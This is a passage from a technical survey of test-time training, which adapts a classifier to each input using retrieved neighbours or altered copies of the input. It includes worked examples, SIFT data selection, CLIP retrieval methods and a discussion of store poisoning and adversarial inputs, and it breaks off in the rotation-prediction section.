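# Adapting a classifier to each input at prediction time: methods, robustness and safety

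## What it means to fit a model to one input

Per-input adaptation means adjusting a trained classifier to each input before classifying that input. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its answers depend on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Normally these stay the same for every later input, and the model is called static. In per-input adaptation, the system takes the input it must classify (the test input), collects some examples that resemble it, trains the model briefly on them and then predicts. It usually discards the change afterwards. The research literature mostly calls this test-time training or test-time adaptation, but both terms also cover methods that adapt one model to many inputs together.

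In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) hid 75% of a single photograph, had a network reconstruct the missing patches, and changed its weights to improve the reconstruction. They did not tell the network what the photograph showed. The classification loss on the image was 4.81 with the original weights, 2.88 after 50 small changes to them, and 2.36 after 500. This loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so it falls as that probability rises. With natural logarithms, the three losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.8%, 5.6% and 9.4%.

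The correct class became more than ten times as probable, but Gandelsman and colleagues report only the losses for this image, so we can't tell whether 9.4% put it ahead of every other class. A single example chosen by the researchers is also weak evidence. Their main benchmark provides better evidence, because a shorter version of the procedure, with 20 changes to the model per image, raised accuracy on all fifteen kinds of image corruption.

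### The adaptation loop

The system first obtains reference examples, the data to which the model will adapt. It can search a reference store for neighbours, which are stored examples close to the test input. The reference store is a collection of labelled examples, often just the training set. Alternatively, the system can make altered copies of the test input, either by augmentation, a change that should leave the class the same, such as a crop or a change of colour, or by hiding patches of a photograph.

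Finding the training images closest to an input requires a measure of distance. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel. Most current systems instead compare images by their features, a list of numbers that a trained network computes partway through processing an image. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a feature space, where images with similar content tend to be near one another. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) used 512 such coordinates from CLIP, a pre-trained image network, and took as neighbours the 50 nearest points in the training set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

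The next component is the adaptation loss, the quantity that adaptation is meant to reduce. With labelled neighbours, the natural choice is their average cross-entropy. Altered copies of the test input have no labels, so the loss must be computed from the input alone, like the reconstruction error above.

The system then lowers this loss by gradient steps. The gradient records how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

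θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; R(x))

Here θ stands for the original weights, x for the test input, R(x) for its reference examples, L for the adaptation loss and η for the size of the step. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, describe the methods that adapt model weights by an update of this kind followed by a prediction. Since many methods take several steps, or solve for the best weights outright, a more general notation is useful:

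θ′ = T(θ, R(x)), and then ŷ = f(x; θ′)

T is the whole update procedure, including the loss, the number and size of the steps, and the choice of which weights may change. Methods vary widely in that last choice. Hübotter and colleagues changed only the final layer of their image classifiers, while Hardt and Sun (2024), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, updated entire networks. The input x affects the answer in two ways. The model classifies x, and x also determines the reference examples used to update the weights. A static model computes f(x; θ), where the weights don't depend on x.

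After each prediction, the system resets to θ before the next input arrives. Hübotter and colleagues measured what happens without this reset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their static model classified 98.57% of the test images correctly, and adapting the final layer separately to each image raised this to 99.01%. When they ran each of ten randomly chosen adapted layers on the entire test set, accuracy fell to 36.38%. This is probably because the neighbours of a handwritten 7 are mostly other 7s, so nothing in the adaptation loss preserves the ability to tell a 3 from an 8. On ImageNet, the same test lowered accuracy much less, from the static model's 78.33% to 77.04%. The harm from skipping the reset therefore depends on the task, but an adapted model is generally poor for inputs other than the one it was adapted to.

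### Four procedures that are easy to confuse with it

A nearest-neighbour vote uses the same store and search but fits no model. It returns the most common label among the neighbours, regardless of where the test input lies among them. Suppose that 30 of 50 neighbours are wolves and 20 are huskies, and that in feature space the wolves lie on one side while the huskies and the test input lie on the other. The vote returns "wolf", but a linear classifier fitted to the 50 examples puts a boundary between the groups and returns "husky". Hübotter and colleagues argue more generally that averaging labels works only where the label hardly varies within the neighbourhood, whereas a fitted model can use whatever structure the neighbourhood has. In their image experiments, the fitted classifier did better than the vote, which predicted poorly on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes.

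Averaging predictions over augmentations changes no weights either. The static model classifies several altered copies of the test input, and the system averages the resulting probabilities. The same copies become part of per-input adaptation once they drive a gradient step. One way to do this uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

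Some methods adjust the weights to lower the entropy of the averaged prediction. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and about 6.9 nats when a thousand classes are equally probable. It can be computed at prediction time because, unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't require the correct label. For the same reason, a confident wrong answer has as low an entropy as a confident right one.

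A language model can instead be given the retrieved examples in its context, the text it reads before answering. The weights stay at θ, so nothing needs to be reset. Hardt and Sun compared the two uses of the same neighbours on the Pile, a large collection of text, with the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The model scored 1.07 bits per byte (lower is better) without neighbours, 1.06 with them in its context and 0.85 after one pass of training over the 50 nearest texts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the context method, because successful systems of that type train the model to use retrieved text, which Hardt and Sun did not have the resources to do. The experiment also measured text prediction rather than classification, so only the distinction between training on neighbours and placing them in the context carries over to classifiers.

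Batch adaptation changes the weights, but it adapts one shared model to many test inputs at once. Streaming adaptation is similar, but it processes inputs in sequence and never resets the model. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents both a per-input version and a streaming one. The per-input version took ten gradient steps on copies of a single image, made a prediction, and discarded the updated weights. The streaming version took one step per image, starting from the weights left by the previous image. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the streaming version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images, so it is useful to keep the updates from earlier inputs.

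The gain from keeping adapted weights or statistics between inputs depends on an assumption, which Sun and colleagues state, that successive inputs come from the same source or from one that changes gradually. Keeping them also makes decisions harder to explain or reproduce, because the same photograph can receive different labels at different times. If the system resets after each input, its answer depends only on the test input, the original weights, the reference store if there is one, and any random choices made in producing the copies. Gandelsman and colleagues reset after every image because they did not want to assume that their test images had anything in common.

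### Where the idea came from

Local fitting is older than neural networks. Cleveland and Devlin (1988), in *Locally Weighted Regression*, trace it to Macaulay's 1931 work, which smoothed time series by fitting polynomials to short stretches of data. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that predictions built from weighted nearest neighbours can be consistent, which for classification means that with enough data the error rate approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve. In 1979 Cleveland introduced the form of locally weighted regression now in common use. For each query, it gives nearby data points more weight than distant ones and fits a line or a low-degree polynomial to the weighted data.

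Those methods build each local model from scratch. Hardt and Sun point out that the starting point doesn't affect the best solution of a linear regression, so T in the notation above ignores θ. Bottou and Vapnik's *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992) started from a trained network instead. By Hardt and Sun's account, they trained a convolutional network, a type suited to images, on handwritten digits. For each test digit, they found the nearest training digits by pixel distance and retrained only the last layer on those, because retraining the whole network each time would have been too slow. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls an error rate of 3.3% on a standard digit benchmark, better than all previous systems. But the method was "quite slow", and three months later Patrice Simard lowered the record error rate to 2.5%, using a better measure of distance between digits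 and no local training.

*SVM-KNN* (Zhang, Berg and colleagues, 2006) applied the same idea to support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The system found the close neighbours of a query image and trained a small support vector machine on them. It beat both a plain neighbour vote and a single global support vector machine on large data sets with many classes. *Can Boosting with SVM as Week Learners Help?* (2016) describes a version of the algorithm that skips training if all the neighbours share one label and returns that label. *Hybrid Machine Learning techniques in the management of harmful algal blooms impact* (2024) describes the same design and has the system discard the local machine after it classifies its one image, which is an early form of the reset.

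The current wave of research began in 2020 with Sun and colleagues, who wanted to cope with distribution shift, whereas earlier work had tried to classify ordinary inputs more accurately. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a network trained on clear photographs has to work in fog. Sun and colleagues had no labelled examples of the new conditions, so they rotated the test image by multiples of 90 degrees and adjusted the network to predict the angle. They then used the adjusted weights to classify the image.

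Adapting to the input cannot correct every shift. Most of the methods that Xiao and Snoek review assume that the inputs look different while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. If only the rule changes, for instance because annotators have redefined a class, adapting to an unlabelled photograph cannot help, because the photograph contains no sign of the change.

### The size of the neighbourhood and the capacity of the model

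Bottou and Vapnik treated local learning as a joint choice of the neighbourhood's size and the local model's capacity, which is the range of patterns it can fit. A high-capacity model can reproduce almost any set of labels on a handful of examples, including mistaken labels, so a small neighbourhood calls for a simple model. A large neighbourhood supports a more flexible model, but it also includes examples less relevant to the test input.

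At one end of this range, fitting the full network to the whole training set gives a static model. At the other, fitting a constant prediction to a few neighbouring examples amounts to a vote, because the constant that minimises cross-entropy is the set of label frequencies. The argument for local learning is that the best setting often lies between the two. *Local Algorithms for Pattern Recognition and Dependencies Estimation* (Vapnik and Bottou, 1993) supplied the theory by extending an existing principle for matching a model's capacity to the amount of data so that it covers local fits.

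The mathematics is simplest for regression, where the task is to predict a number. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, summarise the classical analysis of averaging over k neighbours. Random noise in the data contributes an error of about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the noise, so more neighbours help. Against that stands the error from reaching too far away, which grows with the radius of the neighbourhood. Among n examples in d dimensions the radius is roughly

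R ≈ (k/n)^(1/d)

If a local method uses the 50 nearest neighbours out of a million examples, the radius of the neighbourhood in two dimensions is about 0.007 of the width of the space. In fifty dimensions it is about 0.82, so the "neighbours" come from nearly everywhere. The radius depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of coordinates. Local methods therefore depend heavily on a feature space in which that number is low and examples with similar meanings are close together.

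Banerjee and Sarkar also show the trade-off. They drew 1,000 noisy points from a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end and flattens out towards the other, and trained a new tiny neural network on the neighbours of each query point. With 5 neighbours, the predictions followed the oscillations but were rough where the curve was smooth. With 20, they were accurate on the smooth part but missed the oscillations. The best local setting had a median squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.023 for a single network trained on all the points. That global network had only 16 hidden units, and any single level of smoothing was bound to fit this curve badly, so the size of the gain will not transfer to large image classifiers. Choosing k, the number of neighbours, is difficult for those classifiers too. Hübotter and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet was best at an intermediate neighbourhood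 size, and they leave open whether the best size differs between test inputs. Banerjee and Sarkar conclude that it does for regression, and their final method chooses k separately for each query.

Capacity is harder to judge for a modern network than for a polynomial, because it depends on the training procedure as well as the number of weights. Hübotter and colleagues fitted the final layer of an ImageNet model, which has about half a million weights, to 50 examples. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, although the number of weights alone would suggest that the fit should fail. A few small gradient steps from good starting weights keep the weights close to where they started, however many there are. The number of steps, their size and the choice of layers therefore all limit capacity.

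### Trust in the input and trust in the reference examples

A deployed classifier may receive inputs that an attacker has altered. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to a person, chosen to cause a wrong prediction. It can fool static models too, but under per-input adaptation the perturbed input also helps to set the weights. If the reference examples are altered copies of the test input, all of them are made from the attacker's version, although cropping or blurring may weaken the perturbation. If they are neighbours, the perturbation can move the test input to another part of feature space, so that the search returns examples that are wrong for this input. Checking the store would not reveal the problem, because those examples are genuine and correctly labelled.

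Even when the input is sound, the reference examples may not be trustworthy. The store may contain labelling errors, or someone may have poisoned it by adding or altering data so that a model learns the wrong thing. An attacker who wants to poison a static model has to act before training ends, but a system that retrieves neighbours stays exposed for as long as anyone can write to its store. Each bad example also makes up a larger share of the data. One mislabelled example among 50 neighbours is a fiftieth of the examples in the adaptation loss, whereas one among ImageNet's 1.2 million training images is less than a millionth.

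Hardt and Sun suggest, as an untested idea for future work, that training at prediction time on data from a trusted source might counteract poisoning in the original training data. The retrieved data would have to be cleaner than the original training data. If it is retrieved from the training set itself, as in the ImageNet experiments of Hübotter and colleagues, a search near a poisoned region would retrieve the poisoned examples and give them more weight than they had in the original training.

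## Adapting to labelled neighbours

When the reference examples are labelled, adapting the model is ordinary supervised training on a very small dataset. A classifier with two weights is small enough that we can show every number in the calculation.

### A worked example with three neighbours

A logistic classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into the probability of class 1:

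p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Suppose the trained weights are w = (1, −1) and the test input is x = (1, 1.2). The score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.45, so the static model predicts class 0. The store returns three neighbours, all with correct labels. For each neighbour, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the model's error, p − y, times the neighbour's coordinates, where y is the label.

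| Neighbour | Label y | Score | p | p − y | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | (−0.500, −0.500) |
| (1.1, 1.2) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.475 | −0.525 | (−0.577, −0.630) |
| (0.9, 1.3) | 0 | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.401 | (0.361, 0.522) |

The mean gradient is (−0.239, −0.203). One step of size 1 subtracts it from the weights and gives w′ = (1.239, −0.797). The test input now scores 1.239 − 0.797 × 1.2 = 0.282, so the probability of class 1 is 0.57 and the prediction changes to class 1.

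The same step can be written as a change in the test input's score:

w′·x − w·x = (η/k) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(xᵢ·x), summed over the k neighbours

Each neighbour pushes the score towards its own label. The push is stronger when the model's error on that neighbour is larger and when the neighbour's dot product with the test input is larger. In the example, the two class-1 neighbours contribute 1.10 and 1.33, and the class-0 neighbour contributes −0.99. The average contribution is 0.48, more than enough to outweigh the original score of −0.2. Any step size above about 0.41 would have changed the prediction.

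The step lowers the mean loss on the neighbours from 0.650 to 0.580, but it also moves the class-0 neighbour to a class-1 probability of 0.52, so that neighbour is misclassified. More training could correct this error, but weights that fit all three neighbours can still disagree on the test input. For example, (5, −4) and (1.15, −1) both classify the neighbours correctly, but the first pair puts the test input in class 1 and the second puts it in class 0. With so few examples, the prediction depends on the starting weights and the training procedure as well as on the neighbours.

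### Two implementations

Hübotter and colleagues applied this procedure on a realistic scale to an image classifier, and Hardt and Sun did the same with a language model. A language model needs no separate labels because it learns to predict the next piece of a text, which the text itself provides.

| | Image classifier (Hübotter and colleagues) | Language model (Hardt and Sun) |
|---|---|---|
| Store | ImageNet training set, about 1.2 million labelled photographs | Pile training set, 210 million text sequences |
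| Features | 512 numbers from CLIP, scaled to unit length | 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa, a text model |
| Neighbours | 50 | Up to 50, with most of the gain after 20 |
| Weights changed | Final layer | All |
| Training | Minimise the mean loss over all neighbours | One gradient step per neighbour, nearest first |
| After predicting | Discard the local layer | Restore the original weights |

### Building the store

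The ImageNet system reuses the classifier's own training set. This requires no new labels but adds no new information, so any gain must come from concentrating on the relevant examples. A store of new data can also teach the model something it never learned. GPT-2's training data resembled the web pages in the Pile but included little like the Pile's GitHub code. With Hardt and Sun's method, the 774-million-parameter version improved from 0.96 to 0.88 bits per byte on the web pages and from 1.95 to 0.51 on the code.

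Before deployment, the system computes the features of every stored example and saves them with the example's label. At four bytes per number, the ImageNet features take up about 2.5 gigabytes, which fits in one machine's memory. The Pile features take up 810 gigabytes, or 2.1 terabytes with the texts. Hardt and Sun split them across 180 servers. Each server finds the nearest texts in its portion, and the machine that sent the query merges the results. A query took 1.35 seconds on average.

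Memory use is often easier to reduce than training time. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of Hardt and Sun's work on smaller machines. They kept only each text's position in memory and read the text itself from disk. This reduced the requirement to 32 gigabytes per server across 30 servers, compared with 256 gigabytes in the original setup, but raised the average query time to 5 seconds. Training usually took much longer. With 20 neighbours and the smallest GPT-2 on an older graphics card, a Wikipedia test text took about 13 seconds and a book about 12 minutes. Long neighbours slow training because the system cuts them into pieces and takes a gradient step on each piece.

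Anyone who measures accuracy has to keep the test data out of the store. Hardt and Sun left out the Pile's validation and test sets, but about 4% of the validation texts they tried still had a nearly exact match in the store. In a classifier's store, such a match would come with the correct label, so the test would partly measure lookup. Another problem is specific to language modelling, where the text used to find neighbours is also the text to be predicted. Hardt and Sun therefore retrieved with the first half of each text and evaluated on the second half. Over the whole Pile, the adapted model's bits per byte rose only from 82% to 83% of the static model's, so this overlap explains little of their result. An image doesn't contain its own label, so an image classifier can search with the whole input.

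### Choosing the feature space and distance

The usual distances are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors. For vectors a and b of length 1, the two give the same ranking, because

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 a·b

and a·b is then the cosine similarity. If the lengths vary, a neighbour can be far away merely because its vector is long. As Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, scaling the Pile features to unit length consistently improved the selected data.

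The network that produces the features can matter far more than the distance formula. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation* (Tamim, Alim and colleagues, 2026) compares networks in a system where a frozen CLIP model classifies a stream of images. The system stores some earlier images with the labels CLIP guessed for them, and adjusts each new prediction towards the labels of similar stored images. Only the network used to compare images was changed; the stored images and guessed labels stayed the same. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, the memory added at most 0.44 percentage points of accuracy with CLIP features, but 19.7 points with features from DINOv2-L, a network trained on images without captions.

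For those figures, Tamim and colleagues chose, for each network, the memory weight that worked best on the test images. When they chose the weight on a different dataset, the gains were 0 and 19.2 points, so tuning on the test data does not explain the difference. A likely reason for the difference is that CLIP learns to place an image near its caption. Two photographs of the same class can both be near the right caption without being especially near each other. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Retrieval-Augmented Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, identify the same weakness and search in a space that combines image and text features.

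DINOv2 isn't always the best choice. Four different networks came first across the five image streams that Tamim and colleagues tested. Hübotter and colleagues also improved their ImageNet classifier using CLIP features, although the labels in their store were correct and their test images resembled the training images.

Neighbourhood purity is a way to compare feature spaces that takes little computation. It is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the image, averaged over a sample. Tamim and colleagues used ten neighbours. A builder can compute purity before running any adaptation, using labelled examples from the intended conditions or, if there are no labels, CLIP's predictions. Choosing the network by this label-free version kept 98% of the best available gain on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes, and 90% on ImageNet-A. Tamim and colleagues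 measured purity and gain on the same images, so purity computed on a small sample from a changing stream may be a less reliable guide.

If the system adapts only the final layer, a neighbour's effect on the test input depends on the dot product of their features at that layer, as in the update formula above. A separate network may find a relevant neighbour, but if its features in the classifier are at a right angle to those of the test input, the dot product is zero and training on that neighbour doesn't change the test input's score. It is therefore worth checking that retrieved examples are also similar to the test input in the classifier's own features.

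### Choosing the number of neighbours

In the worked example, the prediction depends on how many neighbours are used. The nearest neighbour is (1.1, 1.2), at a distance of 0.10, followed by (0.9, 1.3) at 0.14 and (1, 1) at 0.20. One step on the nearest alone gives class 1 a probability of 0.76. One step on the nearest two gives 0.49, and one step on all three gives 0.57. The prediction therefore changes from class 1 to class 0 and back, although every label is correct.

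Classifiers with many classes have a further reason to avoid very small neighbourhoods. For a final layer with one set of weights per class, a single gradient step changes the score of class c by

(η/k) Σ (1[yᵢ = c] − p_c(xᵢ)) φ(xᵢ)·φ(x)

where φ stands for the features, p_c for the model's probability of class c, and 1[yᵢ = c] equals 1 if neighbour i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. If no neighbour belongs to class c, every term in the first bracket is negative. As long as the neighbours' features have positive dot products with those of the test input, the score of that class can only fall. A search that misses the correct class therefore trains the model away from it.

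Using more neighbours also takes more time, roughly in proportion when each gets its own gradient step. Hardt and Sun don't recommend a single number, but they found that 20 neighbours gave most of the improvement with less than half the computation of 50. Zhou and colleagues confirmed large gains with 20. With the smallest GPT-2, bits per byte fell to 51% of the original value on GitHub code and to 68% on proceedings of the European Parliament. They also found an improvement on mathematical text for a newer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. All these results are for text prediction, so they suggest only a range to try for a classifier. Held-out labelled inputs can be used to choose a number within that range.

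### Choosing which weights to update

Updating only the final layer takes the least compute. The earlier layers don't change, so if retrieval and classification use the same features, the system can reuse the neighbours' stored features instead of passing the neighbours through the network again. This often performs almost as well as updating more layers. Hübotter and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from adapting the whole network on handwritten digits, and in their experiments on text selection they obtained large gains with GPT-2 by updating only the final layer. However, the final layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. If those features don't differ between two species of bird, no setting of the final layer will separate them.

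A low-rank adapter changes the inside of the network by training relatively few parameters. It leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. For an m-by-n matrix and an adapter of rank r, the system trains r(m + n) parameters instead of mn. With m = n = 1,024 and r = 32, that is 65,536 instead of about a million. To reset the network, the system only has to remove the adapter. Hübotter and colleagues tested adapters on Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, training slightly less than 1% as many parameters as the model has. The adapters learned more slowly than the full model at the same step size, but reached roughly the same performance with a step size ten times larger.

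Updating every weight gives the most freedom but takes the most memory, since the system needs a gradient for each weight and a way to restore the original values. This was practical for Hardt and Sun because they took only one step per neighbour. They also kept each model's default training settings, which avoided a search for new ones. For an image classifier, the final layer is a sensible starting point, and updating more weights is justified only if it improves results on held-out data enough to outweigh the extra memory and computation.

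### Training, stopping and resetting

The two implementations train for very different lengths of time. The image classifier's final layer is fitted closely to its neighbours: after training, it classified 95% of them correctly on ImageNet and all of them on handwritten digits. The language model sees each neighbour once. A short run of training acts much like an explicit penalty on moving away from the original weights θ. Hübotter and colleagues compare one gradient step of size η with the exact solution of

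minimise L(θ′) + (λ/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

and prove that, with λ = 1/η, the two are close if the gradient changes little between the starting weights and the solution. A smaller step thus corresponds to a heavier penalty. This gives a builder two ways to limit the influence of a few unusual neighbours: take fewer or smaller steps, or train for longer with the penalty.

Studies disagree on whether the order of the training steps matters. Hardt and Sun found that going from the nearest neighbour to the farthest worked significantly better than the reverse. They suggest that the first step has the largest effect and should use the best example. Hübotter and colleagues reversed the order on the same collection of text and found no difference in final performance. Their setup differed in several ways, including the scaling of the features, and neither paper identifies the cause of the disagreement. Zhou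 and colleagues did not test the order. Nearest first is the safer default, because it takes no more computation than any other order and the model will have trained on the most relevant examples if the system has to stop early. If order makes no difference, the system can finish sooner by processing several neighbours at once.

Hardt and Sun point out that a system can stop after any neighbour and keep most of the benefit of the steps already taken, which suits applications with a time limit. If a server handles several inputs at the same time, each input needs its own copy of the weights that change, because resetting after each prediction would not stop one user's neighbours from affecting another user's prediction. These copies are small if the system updates only the final layer or an adapter.

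### When the nearest examples repeat one another

A search for the nearest neighbours scores every stored example separately, so it cannot account for two examples providing the same information. Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The two nearest texts both concern his age, but it would be better to replace one of them with a text about his children that is slightly farther from the question. Image stores have the same problem when they contain several frames of one video or many copies of a popular photograph.

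Their alternative, SIFT, chooses examples that together reduce the uncertainty about the test input. It starts from a simplified model in which the class scores are a linear function of known features φ. For a set X of chosen examples, the remaining uncertainty at the test input x is

σ²_X(x) = φ(x)·φ(x) − kᵀ (K + λ′I)⁻¹ k

The vector k contains the dot product of the test input with each chosen example. The matrix K contains the dot products of the chosen examples with one another, I is the identity matrix, and λ′ is a positive constant. Examples similar to the test input make k larger and reduce the uncertainty. If two examples are similar to each other, the corresponding off-diagonal entries of K are larger, which reduces the benefit of choosing both.

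A case with a duplicate shows the difference. Suppose that all features have length 1 and λ′ = 0.1. Example A has a similarity of 0.8 to the test input, and the store contains a second copy of it. Example B has a similarity of only 0.5 to the test input and is at a right angle to A. Before any selection, the uncertainty is 1. Choosing A reduces it to

1 − 0.8²/1.1 = 0.418

A nearest-neighbour search picks the copy of A next, because 0.8 is greater than 0.5. The uncertainty then falls only to

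1 − 2 × 0.8²/2.1 = 0.390

If the system chooses B instead, it falls to

1 − (0.8² + 0.5²)/1.1 = 0.191

SIFT therefore picks B. It adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the least uncertainty. Its first choice is usually the nearest neighbour, so its selections usually start to differ from those of ordinary retrieval at the second example.

The constant λ′ controls how much a repeated example is worth. Hübotter and colleagues show that in a case like this one, SIFT prefers B to the copy of A whenever

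(similarity of B)² > λ′/(2 + λ′) × (similarity of A)²

B needs a similarity of about 0.17 with λ′ = 0.1 and about 0.73 with λ′ = 10, so SIFT would choose the copy in the second case. A large λ′ corresponds to smaller gradient steps and amounts to treating each example as a noisy measurement worth repeating. For the same reason, SIFT can select one example several times. On some test texts it chose a single example for all 50 steps, and on those texts it did much better than training on 50 different neighbours.

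Searching an entire store this way would be slow, so the system first retrieves the 200 nearest neighbours and then selects 50 examples from those. Even with 1,000 candidates, the extra computation added less than 5% to the time of an ordinary search. However, if all 200 candidates are copies of one another, SIFT can select only copies. A builder who expects many duplicates should remove them from the store or retrieve more candidates.

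On the Pile, adapting GPT-2 to the 50 nearest neighbours reduced its bits per byte to 78.3% of the static model's value, and SIFT reduced it to 73.5%. Hübotter and colleagues also simulated a store full of duplicates by training 50 times on the single nearest text, which raised the figure to 133.3%, worse than not adapting the model at all. SIFT had a large advantage over nearest neighbours on computer code and patents, but no advantage on court opinions and mathematics problems.

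Hübotter and colleagues also prove that the uncertainty under SIFT approaches the lowest level possible with the store, and that nearest-neighbour retrieval does not guarantee this. The proof assumes the linear model and that an example helps less the later it is added. The theory treats the next piece of text as a class label, so it applies directly to a classifier with a linear final layer. Hübotter and colleagues tested SIFT only on text, however, and their later work on images used plain nearest neighbours. The formula for σ² contains no labels, so a mislabelled example lowers σ² as much as a correctly labelled one. A low value therefore shows that the store covers this kind of input, but does not show that its labels are right.

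A builder can also use the uncertainty to decide when to stop adapting. After n steps, σ_n (the square root of the uncertainty) had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's remaining error. Hübotter and colleagues approximate the benefit of adaptation by 1/σ_n and stop once this is less than αn, where α is the weight the builder gives to the computation in one step. With α = 0.05, a test input whose σ_n stays near 0.9 because the store contains little relevant data would stop after about 22 steps, while one whose σ_n falls to 0.5 would continue to about 40. A correlation of 0.4 is too weak to predict the result for an individual input, but the rule made the average gain roughly proportional to the computation used.

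### Retrieval for CLIP without labelled examples

Many users of CLIP have only a list of class names. CLIP can still classify a photograph by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a wolf", and choosing the class whose text is most similar. Retrieval methods try to improve this prediction with images or captions that nobody has labelled for the task. Most of these methods adjust the prediction without changing any weights, so they are closely related to per-input adaptation as defined here.

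In *RA-TTA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built their store from web images whose captions mention the target classes. A language model writes descriptions of each class's visible features in advance, such as the shape of a car's headlights. For each test image, the system finds the 20 descriptions that match it best, groups them by class and retrieves 20 images that match each group. It gives those images the group's class as a pseudo-label, a label guessed by a model. The system then measures how well the test image agrees with each group's images on the chosen features. It averages the resulting prediction with CLIP's original one, giving the more certain prediction somewhat more weight.

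The system selects descriptions by comparing each one with the test image and 100 altered copies of it. It uses a high percentile of the similarities, such as the 75th, instead of the maximum, to discount a description that matches only a few cropped copies, perhaps because of an object in the background. Retrieving images through descriptions also helps to avoid irrelevant matches. An image-to-image search might match a car to others with a ski box on the roof, whereas a search for its headlight shape returns images that help to identify the model. On a dataset of aircraft types, with the rest of the method switched off, description-based retrieval reached 30.9% accuracy, compared with 29.4% for image-to-image retrieval.

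The full method raised CLIP's average accuracy across 13 datasets from 66.1% to 73.1%. A competing method that uses similar written descriptions but no retrieved images reached 70.8%, so the descriptions probably account for about two thirds of the gain. The computation took about 0.12 seconds per image on a graphics card, much less time than fine-tuning a language model on long texts.

Tamim and colleagues' system takes its store from the incoming images themselves. For each class, it keeps a limited number of images on which the prediction was most confident. It then adds the following amount to CLIP's score for class c, multiplied by a fixed weight:

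2 Σ exp(−5(1 − qᵢ·q)), summed over stored images with pseudo-label c

Here q and qᵢ are the unit-length features of the test image and a stored image. A stored image with similarity 1 contributes 2, and one with similarity 0.5 contributes 0.16. One gradient step on a final layer also weights each neighbour's contribution by similarity, but it scales that contribution by the model's error on the neighbour, which this formula leaves out. The memory carries over from one image to the next, like the weights in streaming adaptation. The system needs no store in advance, but the memory can't help with the first image. Using one view of each image, the system corrected 1,074 of CLIP's errors, while averaging over 64 altered copies corrected 878 and took about seven times as long.

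Captions can play a similar part. According to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), *X-MoRe* retrieves relevant captions and combines a prediction based on them with one based on the image. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) presents a method for photographs that contain several objects, and this method does change parameters. It retrieves the most similar caption for each altered copy of the test image. A caption that mentions a dog and a bicycle supplies both labels, so it can serve as a labelled stand-in for an image. The method uses the captions and the altered copies to tune CLIP's prompts, the trainable part of the text input, for that one photograph. Both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen because a single photograph is too little data to retrain them.

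More elaborate methods of this kind are not reliably better. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a benchmark of test-time adaptation for models like CLIP, found limited gains over early methods, often with a loss of trustworthiness. Tamim and colleagues tried extending their own system with a step that refines the pseudo-labels, a second memory of evidence against classes, and a weight that varies with the model's uncertainty. With all three additions, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 65.3% to 62.1%, so they kept the simpler version.

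## Adapting to altered copies of the input

A system without a reference store can learn only from the test input. It can train the network on a task whose answer is already known, such as predicting how far a program has rotated the photograph, but this requires a network with an extra branch for that task. It can also compare the network's predictions on several altered copies of the input, which should all get the same label, and adjust the weights until one class dominates. This method works with almost any trained classifier.

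### Predicting a rotation

Self-supervised training uses labels that a program can produce from the input. In the rotation task of Sun and colleagues, the program rotates the input by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and uses the angle as the label. The early layers of their network, with weights θₑ, compute features for two branches. One branch, with weights θₘ, predicts the class, and the other, with weights θₛ, predicts the angle.

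Before deployment, both branches train together on n labelled images:

minimise (1/n) Σ [ℓₘ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θₑ, θₘ) + ℓₛ(xᵢ; θₑ, θₛ)]

Here ℓₘ is the cross-entropy for the class and ℓₛ the cross-entropy for the angle. A test input has no label y, so only the second term is available at prediction time:

θₑ(x) = the θₑ that approximately minimises ℓₛ(x; θₑ, θₛ)

The network then classifies x with θₑ(x) and the original θₘ, so the unchanged class branch receives different features. Each gradient step uses a new set of randomly cropped and mirrored copies. Updating θₛ as well made almost no difference. An ordinary classifier has no angle branch, so its owner has to retrain it before using this method.

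It isn't obvious why getting better at angles should help with classes. For a small step of size η on the shared weights,

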